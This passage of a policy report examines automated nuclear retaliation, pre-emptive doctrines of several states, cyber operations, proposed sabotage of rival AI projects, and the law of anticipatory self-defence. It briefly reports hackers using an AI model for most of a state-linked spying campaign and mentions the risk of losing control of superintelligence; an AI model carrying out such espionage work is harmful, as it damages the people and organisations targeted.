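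Automated retaliation systems could also be hacked. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that terrorists or a third country could try to trick a system into starting a war between their enemies, and that a rival could try to disable it before attacking. Johnson adds that attackers could corrupt the data the software learns from. The speed of these systems makes any resulting error harder to correct. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. The market recovered, but the bombing of a city could not be undone.

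O'Brien would rather protect the people who decide whether to retaliate. He suggests mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and submarines that carry sealed orders for use if the government is destroyed. The submarines seem the best option, because they protect both the weapons and the order to use them, and their captains can wait for days before concluding that the country has been destroyed.

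### Three experiments on a threat against NATO

All of this concerns retaliation for a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation could also help an aggressor. Participants in their experiments read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets, including some in Britain, at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

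In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed in both versions that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was switched on. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should join in crossing it.

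The first study's wording stressed that "a computer—rather than Putin" would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that this emphasis might exaggerate the effect, since a real system might have an override, so they removed it from the second study, along with the matching sentence about Putin. They reused the new wording with members of the British parliament and, because they had so few, showed each MP both versions in random order.

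| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Versions each person saw | One | One | Both |
| Effect of automation on perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up significantly | None (about 39% either way) |
| Effect on support for crossing the line | Down significantly | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
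| Effect on perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up over 13 points | Up significantly | No significant effect |

In the first study, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would decide. Still, 42 to 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article by Schwartz and Horowitz for a general audience, reports a rise of over 13 points in the perceived likelihood of nuclear use among more than 1,000 citizens. This appears to be the second study's result. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

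The results are not very consistent. According to the theory, automation makes people believe the threat, and that belief makes them back down. Only the first study found both effects. In the second, people believed the automated threat more but were not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down, even though they did not think nuclear use was any more likely.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The study tested neither explanation. More simply, some MPs may have given different answers because each saw both versions and could easily tell what the researchers had changed. With 117 MPs, a nine-point difference is also fairly uncertain, though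 chance alone would produce one that large only about 2 per cent of the time.

Fear of an accident is a weaker reason to give in than it may appear. The question was about Russia using nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. Obeying wouldn't remove that risk unless Russia then switched the automated system off, so NATO might do better to demand that Russia switch it off first.

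Schwartz and Horowitz also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening, and so to increase support for military spending and reduce support for British nuclear disarmament. The first study found no significant change in any of these, and the researchers didn't ask the MPs about them. This could mean that automating a state's threats provokes little extra political backlash. But participants in both groups had just read that Russia had invaded an ally and threatened Britain with nuclear weapons, so there was little room for their alarm to grow. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a rival would react if it discovered such a system in peacetime.

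A real government would also have to persuade its enemy that the machine existed. In the experiment, trusted intelligence agencies confirmed that it did. A real enemy would have reason to doubt the claim, because leaders dislike giving up control, no state would show a rival its source code, and any state could bluff. North Korea has written automatic retaliation into its nuclear law, but a law doesn't prove that a machine is switched on. By the calculation for Westland above, a small chance that the machine is real might be enough to deter, but people facing an invasion of an ally may not reason that way.

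In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, considers this strong reply useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion. The episode is a poor test of the theory because Medvedev hadn't set a red line or said that anyone had switched the system on, but it does show that mentioning the system can provoke a rival as well as frighten it.

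### What sets the machine off

Automated retaliation can reduce pre-emption, but it can also encourage coercion, depending largely on what triggers the launch. A system that launches only after nuclear explosions threatens only a state that has already attacked, and it gives its owner a reason to wait. Such a system could in principle prevent first strikes, though there is little evidence that the Soviet Perimeter system ever did. If a missile warning triggers the launch, the owner no longer has time to wait, and a false alarm can lead to a first strike. If the system launches when an ally comes to Estonia's defence, it protects an invader's conquest. The experiments suggest that this kind of threat could sway some people, which may be enough to tempt a leader who is losing a war to try it.

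A coercive machine could also create a new reason to strike first. If NATO learned that Russia was about to switch on the system in the Estonia scenario, it might hack or bomb the sensors or command links first. Russia could mistake such an attack for the start of a nuclear war, particularly if Perimeter used the same links. NATO would also struggle to tell a defensive system from a coercive one, because Russia could keep the same bunkers and command missiles and change only the condition in the software.

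## Pre-emptive doctrines under debate

Published doctrine is the main public evidence of which triggers states have chosen. Doctrines can be compared by what triggers action, who decides, what machines do, and how rivals interpret the doctrine. Governments write doctrine partly to impress their rivals and may not follow it in a crisis, so a state's recorded actions deserve more weight than its published doctrine.

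### South Korea's Kill Chain

South Korea's Kill Chain is a plan to destroy North Korean missiles before they launch. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the South would strike if it saw signs that North Korea was about to fire a ballistic or nuclear-armed missile at it. Kill Chain is one part of what Seoul calls its three-axis system. The other two are missile defences, which would intercept whatever North Korea managed to launch, and a retaliation plan to destroy North Korea's leadership and military facilities. The Japan Times (2022) reports that Kill Chain might also target senior North Korean leaders before any launch.

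South Korea is unusually open about its pre-emptive doctrine. The Asia Business Daily article *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop* describes Kill Chain as a pre-emptive strike made in self-defence once South Korea has confirmed signs of an attack. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, defends it as anticipatory self-defence, arguing that a state can hardly stop a ballistic missile after launch. The institute describes anticipatory self-defence as a well-accepted legal idea, although lawyers still dispute it.

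The president commands South Korea's armed forces. The new Strategic Command opened in October 2024, and War on the Rocks reports that it would control all three programmes. These accounts don't specify which signs would be enough or how certain the president would have to be.

When South Korea's defence ministry first described Kill Chain in the early 2010s, the plan allowed about 30 minutes from detection to impact. The first column below shows that plan. The other columns use invented figures to show how much time faster software and faster weapons would each save.

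| Minutes needed to | Original plan | Faster software | Faster weapon | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and identify the launcher | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Decide | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Strike | 25 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 27 | 11 | 8 |

The original plan could work against a missile that needs 40 minutes of fuelling in the open. North Korea has since built solid-fuel missiles, which need no fuelling before launch. If one can fire ten minutes after leaving its tunnel, only the strike in the last column is fast enough. Software alone saves three minutes, but the strike would still arrive far too late. Once South Korea has a weapon that arrives in six minutes, though, saving those three minutes makes the difference between success and failure, and two of them are saved by shortening the time for deciding.

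The Korea Times' *S. Korea conducts 1st test launch of hypersonic glide vehicle* (2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung watched the test on 8 October and inspected the Hyunmoo-5, a large ballistic missile. Honrada (2026), in *South Korea's hypersonic leap runs into North Korea's nuclear wall*, describes the glide vehicle as a counterstrike weapon and the Hyunmoo-5 as a bunker-buster. Either weapon could serve for retaliation or a first strike, and North Korea can't tell from a test which use South Korea intends.

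*Defense Innovation 4.0*, from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, calls for an "AI-based decision and unmanned strike system" as part of the three-axis defence. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) lists plans for Kill Chain to use AI to identify and track targets, which is meant to shorten strike decisions and reduce errors. Plans for missile defence include automated management of engagements and algorithms to reduce false alarms. Under the retaliation plan, software would manage target lists and assess damage. The Korea Economic Institute (2026) describes AI as a key tool for shortening the time from detection to strike.

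Deployment is further behind. Choi's account of AI in the three-axis system relies on a 2022 article in South Korea's military newspaper. The AI that Choi describes as already in use monitors border surveillance footage. The ministry wants an "AI staff officer" by 2028, and an AI-assisted command system for South Korean and American forces is due in 2029. The ministry quadrupled its budget for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving to 142.7 billion won in 2026. Herald Business' *Defense Security Command overhaul, service academy merger under review* puts the budget for the whole three-axis system at 8.8 trillion won, up 21.3 per cent on 2025. The AI budget equals about 1.6 per cent of that total. Satellites, aircraft and missiles still account for most of the effort. There is no public evidence that software can start a Kill Chain strike.

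### North Korea's "automatic" nuclear strike

North Korea's parliament replaced its 2013 nuclear law in September 2022. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* lists five situations in which the new law permits nuclear use. They include an actual or suspected attack on the leadership, an attack that North Korea judges imminent, a long conventional war that it wants to end or win, and a catastrophic crisis that threatens the state. NK News' *Full text* points out that the imminent attack could be non-nuclear. The law therefore permits a pre-emptive strike, and DW's *N. Korea threatens nuclear strikes if 'provoked'* (2022) reports that state media presented this as self-defence.

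Under North Korea's nuclear law, Kim Jong Un alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, with one exception. If an attack endangers his command and control, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance (quoted in Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). Lincoln Daily News' *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* interprets the clause as a response to Kim's fear of being killed in a strike. Davenport notes that the United States and South Korea had rehearsed such strikes in joint exercises.

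Officers with standing orders to launch if they lose contact with Pyongyang would also satisfy the word "automatically" in the clause, and such orders are easier to set up than an automatic launch system. Honrada's article mentions the North's "automated nukes", but North Korea has published nothing that describes sensors or software connected to a launch order. Unless evidence of such a system appears, the clause is better classed as delegation to people than as an automated response.

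North Korea's revised constitution supports this reading. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that parliament amended the constitution in March 2026, South Korea released a copy in May, and North Korea posted the text in November. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may" delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. Permission to delegate is much weaker than an automatic strike. The News conflated the two in May by presenting the 2022 clause as part of the constitutional change.

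Analysts disagree about how new North Korea's delegation of nuclear command is. Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) says the constitutional article is North Korea's first mention of such delegation, and suggests that Kill Chain and South Korea's retaliation plan may be the reason for it. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article probably makes public what North Korea had already planned. 38 North is more convincing, because the 2022 clause makes little sense unless somebody other than Kim can launch. Both say North Korea wants its enemies to know that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear strike. The historian Andrei Lankov told The News that the killing of much of Iran's leadership in 2026 was the "wake-up call". The killings may explain the timing of the constitutional text, but the 2022 clause predates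 the war by more than three years.

### How each Korea shortens the other's time

North Korea's mobile solid-fuel missiles leave South Korea less time between the first sign of a launch and the launch itself. South Korea responds by using faster weapons and software, or by acting on earlier and weaker signs. North Korea must then assume it could lose its missiles, and possibly Kim Jong Un, within minutes of an alarm. It can launch sooner or authorize more people to launch. If it does either, South Korea has even less time and must hit more targets at once.

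Choi warns that this sequence could lead North Korea to use its nuclear weapons early if it believes the South's AI-assisted forces could find and destroy them. APLN warns of the same collision between the two doctrines but does not give AI a special role in it. Both arguments concern what could happen. No public record shows North Korea changing its launch procedures because of South Korean AI, and the 2022 law predates most of the South's current AI projects. Accurate missiles and good satellites are enough to create the fear that drives this sequence, even without AI.

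Delegation can also make a first strike less likely because, like Perimeter, it makes retaliation more certain. The size of North Korea's arsenal is another deterrent to a South Korean first strike. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that the North had about 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. If a strike destroyed 90 per cent of the arsenal, 6 to 10 weapons would survive. If the arsenal grew to 150, South Korea would have to destroy 96 per cent to leave only six. Missile defences might stop some of the survivors, but no president could count on that, so South Korea has a strong reason to hold back unless an attack looks almost certain.

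This reassurance is limited because North Korea's trigger is danger to its command system, and several things besides an attack on Kim could look like such a danger. South Korea might bomb only launchers but cut a cable that also served a command bunker. A power failure during a crisis could also cut off the bunker's communications. Han notes that North Korea regularly rehearses nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, so its officers know what they would be expected to do next.

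Rivals have seen both doctrines as threats. A joint American and South Korean statement in 2022 called North Korea's law "escalatory and destabilizing". South Korea has kept its approach through a change of government. President Yoon Suk-yeol re-emphasized Kill Chain in 2022. President Lee has removed propaganda loudspeakers from the border and proposed peace talks, yet the three-axis budget has grown and he has urged researchers to deploy the hypersonic weapon quickly.

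North Korea fired an intermediate-range missile on 3 October 2026, South Korea tested its glide vehicle on 8 October, and North Korea fired ballistic missiles on 12 October. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) cites a South Korean military spokesman as saying that the 3 October launch was a protest against the South's successful test. This can't be right, because the South's test came five days later. The explanation would fit the launches on 12 October, though weapons programmes also have their own timetables.

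### Russia, China and the United States

Russia, China and the United States each plan, or reportedly plan, to be able to fire nuclear missiles before an enemy's missiles land. These plans are framed as retaliation, but like any launch on warning they rely on sensors, so a false alarm could lead to a first strike.

President Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. It lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is reliable information that an enemy has launched ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies. Another, added in 2024, is reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off in a massed attack and crossed Russia's border. The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

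The new condition makes more kinds of mistakes possible. A ballistic missile attack on Russia would very probably be nuclear, whereas a wave of drones almost never is. Radar operators may have trouble telling decoys from cruise missiles, and conventional cruise missiles from nuclear ones. Requiring that the attack has crossed the border offers some protection, because it excludes exercises that stay outside Russian airspace.

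Russia's behaviour shows that the condition allows it to consider using nuclear weapons but does not trigger their use automatically. Russia reported shooting down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night in March 2025. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit bombers in Russia's nuclear forces, which came close to meeting another of the five conditions, an attack on facilities Russia needs for nuclear retaliation. Russia did not use nuclear weapons either time, though a machine programmed to follow the text literally might have. American officials said in November 2024 that they saw no reason to change their own nuclear posture, which suggests that they read the revision mainly as a warning against helping Ukraine.

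China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in an arms control white paper in November 2025. In its annual reports on China's military, the Pentagon says that China is also developing an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch after detecting an incoming attack. According to the 2025 report, Chinese satellites can detect a missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, gives the American account some support by describing launching after confirming that enemy missiles are on their way but before they explode.

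A country can sincerely hold both a no-first-use policy and a launch-on-warning policy, since a counterstrike follows the enemy's first use. But keeping the no-first-use promise depends on the quality of the warning system. For decades China kept its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to absorb an attack before replying, so a false alarm could do little harm. If it moves to launching on warning, a false alarm could lead it to break its promise unintentionally. The final decision rests with the Communist Party's top leadership, through the Central Military Commission that Xi Jinping chairs. American planners tend to see the posture as part of a larger nuclear build-up. Chinese planners can describe it as a response to American missile defences and accurate conventional missiles, which threaten a small force that waits to be attacked before replying.

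The American version is called launch under attack. The president alone can order it, after satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and radars confirm the missiles in flight. The two sensor types work on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, kept the ability to launch under attack but added that the United States does not rely on it, because enough of its forces would survive a first strike. Unlike China, the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its rivals worry about American first use as well as launch under attack.

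On 9 November 1979 American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes, but fighters had already taken off. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false reports of missiles. Data from independent sensors exposed the error both times, but the faults arose in the computers that combined and displayed the data, where modern AI would also likely be used.

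All three countries automate detection and tracking. The American review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The only public evidence that any of the three lets a machine order a nuclear launch is a retired Russian general's claim that Perimeter has an automatic mode. No public evidence shows that AI led any of them to adopt its present doctrine.

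### Japan's counterstrike capability

Japan's government says its plans are not pre-emptive. Its National Security Strategy of December 2022 introduced a "counterstrike capability", meaning long-range missiles that could hit an enemy's territory to prevent further attacks on Japan. The same document rules out striking first when no armed attack has occurred. Japan may use force only if it has been attacked, or if an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival. It must also have no other means available and use the minimum force necessary. The prime minister gives the order, normally after parliament approves.

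Japanese governments have long held that an attack "occurs" when the enemy sets about attacking, which can be before anything hits Japan. In January 2003 Shigeru Ishiba, then head of the Defense Agency, said Japan could treat an attack as having begun if North Korea announced that it would turn Tokyo into a sea of fire and started fueling its missiles. If Japan then destroyed the missiles on the launch pad, its lawyers would call this a response to an attack that had begun, but in ordinary military usage it would be a pre-emptive strike. The trigger would be much like Kill Chain's.

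The resemblance has limits. In Ishiba's example, the enemy declares its intention to attack and starts fuelling a missile, which is better evidence than a launcher leaving its garrison. But solid-fuel missiles do not need fuelling before launch, and an enemy planning a surprise would not announce it. A Japanese government that wanted to stop the first missile would therefore have to infer intent from weaker signs. It could avoid this problem by accepting the first strike and firing to prevent a second, which is the case the 2022 strategy emphasises.

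North Korea's foreign ministry rejected the distinction within days and called Japan's new capability a means of pre-emptive attack. Japan has ordered about 400 American Tomahawk missiles and developed a longer-range version of its own Type 12 missile. A rival can't tell from these missiles whether Japan would wait for an attack before firing them.

The documented link between Japan's counterstrike doctrine and AI is indirect. In July 2024 the country's defence ministry published a policy that lists target detection, intelligence analysis and command among its priorities for AI, all of which could help with a counterstrike. No public document authorises the use of software to determine that an attack on Japan has begun.

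### NATO and hybrid attacks

NATO has debated pre-emptive action against hybrid attacks, which combine sabotage, cyberattacks, drone incursions and other hostile acts short of open war, but it has no pre-emptive doctrine for them. At the end of November 2025, Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chaired NATO's Military Committee, told the *Financial Times* that the alliance was considering "being proactive instead of reactive", especially against cyberattacks. He suggested that a pre-emptive strike could count as defensive action, but acknowledged that this was far from NATO's normal way of thinking.

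Dragone also raised practical difficulties, including legal authority, jurisdiction and who would carry out such an action. Weeks earlier, a Finnish court had dismissed a case against officers of the *Eagle S*, a tanker whose anchor had damaged cables in the Baltic, because it found that Finland lacked jurisdiction. If a court can't settle responsibility for damaged cables after months of investigation, NATO will find it hard to justify stopping a ship before it does any damage.

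NATO's 32 members can each act alone, but the alliance acts by consensus, which makes a rushed collective decision unlikely. It is also unclear whether "pre-emptive" is the right word. If Russia is already sabotaging cables every few months, disabling the hackers or ships responsible could be a response to a continuing campaign. If NATO has no evidence of a specific coming attack and wants only to weaken Russia's ability to mount one, the action would be preventive.

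Russia's foreign ministry called the admiral's remarks extremely irresponsible and a sign that NATO was ready to escalate. NATO had not adopted a pre-emptive doctrine, which suggests that careless talk about pre-emption can cause some of the same harm as adopting one. Dragone's proposal involved no documented automated response.

### Cyber operations

In cyberspace, some states already act before an attack reaches them. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy introduced "defend forward", a policy to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", even when that activity falls short of armed conflict. Before then, American forces had mostly responded to intrusions only after they occurred. A 2018 presidential directive made it easier for the defence secretary to approve operations without going through the White House each time. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command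 reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had run disinformation campaigns in the United States.

Much of this work is milder than the name suggests. In "hunt forward" missions, a partner country invites American specialists to search its networks for intruders. Disrupting a server that is about to send malicious software is closer to pre-emption, while weakening a hacking group that has no known plan to attack is preventive. China's government regularly cites American operations of this kind as proof that the United States is the world's leading hacker.

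In May 2025, Japan passed a law that allows what it calls active cyber defence, under tighter controls. The government may collect technical data, such as internet addresses, from communications that cross Japan's borders to find the servers that attackers use. Police, or the armed forces in the most serious cases, may then break into a server and disable it. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, and must consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad. In an emergency, they can act without this approval and report to the commission afterwards.

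The Japanese law makes an unusually clear distinction between automation and force. It requires software to filter the collected data automatically, so that officials see technical information but not the content of messages. People still decide whether to disable a server, but a state that owns or hosts the server might regard the operation as an attack on its territory.

Automated action is easier in cyber defence than in any other area of warfare. Security software already blocks suspicious traffic in milliseconds, and a mistaken block is usually easy to reverse. Attackers are automating too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign. A defender who needs an hour to approve each response may fall behind such a campaign, but defenders can block traffic on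 their own networks without entering anyone else's.

Automated retaliation is riskier. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told *Wired* in 2014 that the US National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could detect a cyberattack and retaliate without human involvement. He feared that an attacker in China could route an attack through Russia and cause the United States to hit a Russian hospital. The agency has never confirmed that the program existed, so his account is weak evidence of American practice, but the risk of retaliating against the wrong country is real.

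The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea shows how an attacker can frame another country. Malicious software disrupted the organisers' computers during the opening ceremony, and some of its code appeared to link it to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that somebody had forged the link, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. An automated system that relied on the forged link would have retaliated against North Korea, on a peninsula where both sides were already prepared to strike first.

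Attribution matters less when the aim is only to stop an attack. A defender can disable a server without knowing who controls it, though the server may turn out to belong to a bystander. Punishing a government, or deciding that a hack is the start of a war, requires knowing who was responsible, which can take months to establish.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, applies pre-emption to the development of AI itself. It argues that a state close to building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would threaten every other state, because that state might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would deter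 states from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference, such as cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, states might attack power plants or bomb data centres. They present this partly as a description of how states would behave anyway, and partly as a system that governments should make more stable, for instance by building data centres away from cities and agreeing on the steps of escalation.

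Such sabotage is preventive rather than pre-emptive, and the paper refers to it as "preventive sabotage". An unfinished AI project is not an imminent attack, just as the Osirak reactor was not one in 1981. Sabotage would be pre-emptive only if a state had good evidence that a rival was about to use a finished system against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing to build human-level AI. They consider it especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. However, they allow that carefully designed deterrence might help to discourage racing.

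Detection is the main difficulty. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that superintelligence deterrence has an "observability problem", because states can't see reliably how close a rival is. Suppose 20 large projects are under way abroad and one is dangerous. If intelligence agencies correctly flag a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 20 per cent of the time, they will flag 4.7 projects on average, and only 19 per cent of those will be dangerous. At those odds, cheap, reversible sabotage might still seem worthwhile, but bombing would not.

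Other critics question the nuclear analogy. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr pointed out in 2025 that mutual assured destruction deters an attack by threatening retaliation, whereas this proposal requires states to attack first to stop a technology. Their comparison is sound, because a state that relies on sabotage has to keep judging when to act, while a nuclear power can keep the peace by doing nothing. A rival also has a strong incentive to hide or harden its data centres. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that deterrence would need clearer red lines, drawn early enough for states to act on them.

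Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence has worked before without perfectly clear red lines. That is true of the Cold War, but the red lines then mostly concerned armies and missiles, which are easier to see than progress in software. No government has adopted the proposal as declared doctrine. It makes AI the target of attack but does not depend on automated weapons or decisions, although cyber tools could automate some of the sabotage.

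### The doctrines compared

In the table, "none documented" means that no public evidence shows machines starting the action, even where they help to find targets.

| Doctrine and type | What triggers action | Who decides | What is automated | How rivals read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Kill Chain: pre-emptive | Signs of an imminent missile launch | President, through Strategic Command | AI for targeting planned; automatic strike: none documented | As a threat to North Korea's leaders and arsenal |
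| North Korea, 2022 law: pre-emptive and retaliatory | Attack judged imminent, or danger to nuclear command | Kim, or officers he has authorised | Law calls for an "automatic" strike; machine launch: none documented | As escalatory, and as a response to fear of decapitation |
| Russia, 2024 doctrine: retaliatory in form; also allows nuclear first use | Missile launch, or massed air attack crossing the border, among others | President | Much of the warning assessment; Perimeter reportedly has an automatic mode | Largely as a warning over Ukraine |
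| China, early-warning counterstrike (reported): retaliatory in form | Detection of incoming missiles | Top party leadership | Detection; launch decision: none documented | As part of a nuclear build-up |
| United States, launch under attack: retaliatory in form | Satellite and radar warning of missiles | President | Detection and tracking; launch decision: none documented | With suspicion, alongside missile defences and first-use options |
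| Japan, counterstrike: officially not pre-emptive | An armed attack that has begun | Prime minister, normally with parliament's approval | AI for detection planned; strike decision: none documented | By North Korea as pre-emptive |
| NATO, hybrid attacks: a debate, not a doctrine | Undecided | Allies by consensus, or members alone | None documented | By Russia as readiness to escalate |
| United States, defend forward: ranges from response to prevention | Hostile cyber activity at its source | President or defence secretary | Much detection and blocking; automatic retaliation: unconfirmed | By China as proof of American hacking |
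| Japan, active cyber defence: response or pre-emption | Signs of a serious cyberattack | Police or armed forces, normally with a commission's approval | Data filtering; disabling servers: none documented | Possibly as a breach of sovereignty by the state hosting the server |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*: preventive, a proposal | A rival's bid for dominance through AI | Each government | None required; AI is the target | Critics expect concealment and escalation |

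## How pre-emption becomes normal: law, practice and the strikes on Iran

South Korea has never carried out a Kill Chain strike, and no country has ever launched nuclear missiles on warning. But Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again on 28 February 2026, and called both attacks self-defence. If other governments accept that claim, states will find it easier to strike first again. To judge whether they have, we need to know what the law allowed before the attacks.

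### The Caroline formula and the UN Charter

Lawyers usually trace anticipatory self-defence to the burning of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying rebels against British rule. In December 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River at night, boarded the boat, set it on fire and sent it drifting towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died, and Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need to act that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force must not be excessive. Lawyers now call these requirements necessity and proportionality.

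The *Caroline* was already helping an armed rebellion when the British burned it, so the case is an odd foundation for a right to strike before an attack begins. Webster also probably set a standard he thought Britain could not meet.

The UN Charter of 1945 made the rules stricter. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, but the Security Council can authorise exceptions, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some states, especially in the Global South, take those words literally and reject anticipatory self-defence, as the lawyer Marko Milanovic explained to Middle East Eye. Others, including the United States, argue that "inherent" preserved the older right, including the right to stop an imminent attack. Brian Finucane, a former US government lawyer, writes in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification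 for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that even under this broader reading, force is necessary only if diplomacy and other peaceful means are unavailable or exhausted.

### How near is imminent?

States that accept anticipatory self-defence disagree about how close the attack must be. Chatham House's *President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) sets a strict test, requiring the enemy to have readied its forces for an immediate attack and decided to launch it. It gives Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt as a lawful example, but historians still dispute whether Egypt had decided to attack. A government that has to judge a rival's intentions quickly will therefore struggle to apply this test.

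Under a more permissive reading, a state may strike first if it is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts preferred this to a test based only on time. The Obama administration's 2016 report on the use of force listed several factors to weigh, including the probability of an attack, its likely scale and whether there would be a later chance to stop it.

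President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 had stretched the term further. It acknowledged that lawyers usually looked for a visible mobilisation of enemy forces, but argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would give no such sign, and that the United States should act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". An attack with no known time or place is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so much of what the strategy called pre-emption was prevention.

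The drafters reasoned that a greater threat makes inaction riskier, which resembles the *a/b* rule. In the hypothetical crisis, Eastland needed 40 per cent certainty, but it would need only 1 per cent if a new weapon raised its loss from being struck first from 100 to 4,000. Webster's formula doesn't allow a lower threshold for a worse weapon, because a worse weapon doesn't make its use any more immediate.

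The readings lead to different answers for Eastland:

| Reading | What must be true before a state strikes | Bombing Westland's launchers before midnight | Bombing the launcher factory two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51 taken literally | An armed attack has begun | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Strict imminence | The enemy is ready and has decided to attack | Lawful only with good evidence of that decision | Unlawful |
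| Last window of opportunity | An attack is coming and waiting would leave no effective defence | Possibly lawful | Usually unlawful |
| 2002 strategy | The threat is grave enough, even if its timing is unknown | Probably allowed | Possibly allowed |

Eastland could easily misuse the last-window test. Westland's launchers will scatter at midnight whether or not Westland intends to fire them, so the deadline is not evidence that an attack is coming, and Eastland still has to show that separately.

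Finucane notes that the Bush administration's legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 relied on Iraq's breach of a UN ceasefire resolution, not on the administration's new theory. But the theory's influence remained in dispute. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, explained how the Obama administration judged imminence, and the law professor Jack Goldsmith called the approach virtually equivalent to Bush's. Daniel Bethlehem, once the British foreign ministry's chief lawyer, saw a big difference, according to Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine*. The 2016 factors include the immediacy and probability of an attack, which supports Bethlehem's view, but they set no minimum for either.

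### What normalisation requires

Striking first is becoming normal if states do it repeatedly and claim it is lawful, and other states accept it. Customary international law forms in much the same way, through widespread practice that states believe to be lawful. But conduct can become normal without becoming legal, as speeding has on many roads.

The International Court of Justice considered what happens when states keep breaking a rule in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined its harbours, and said it was defending El Salvador and other neighbours. The court rejected that defence. It also held that when a state appears to break a rule but pleads an exception within it, the plea serves to "confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not it is justified. By pleading an exception, the state accepts that the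 rule applies to it.

The judges did not rule on whether anticipatory self-defence is lawful, because neither side had raised it. They said that the law might change if a state claimed a new exception and other states agreed with it in principle.

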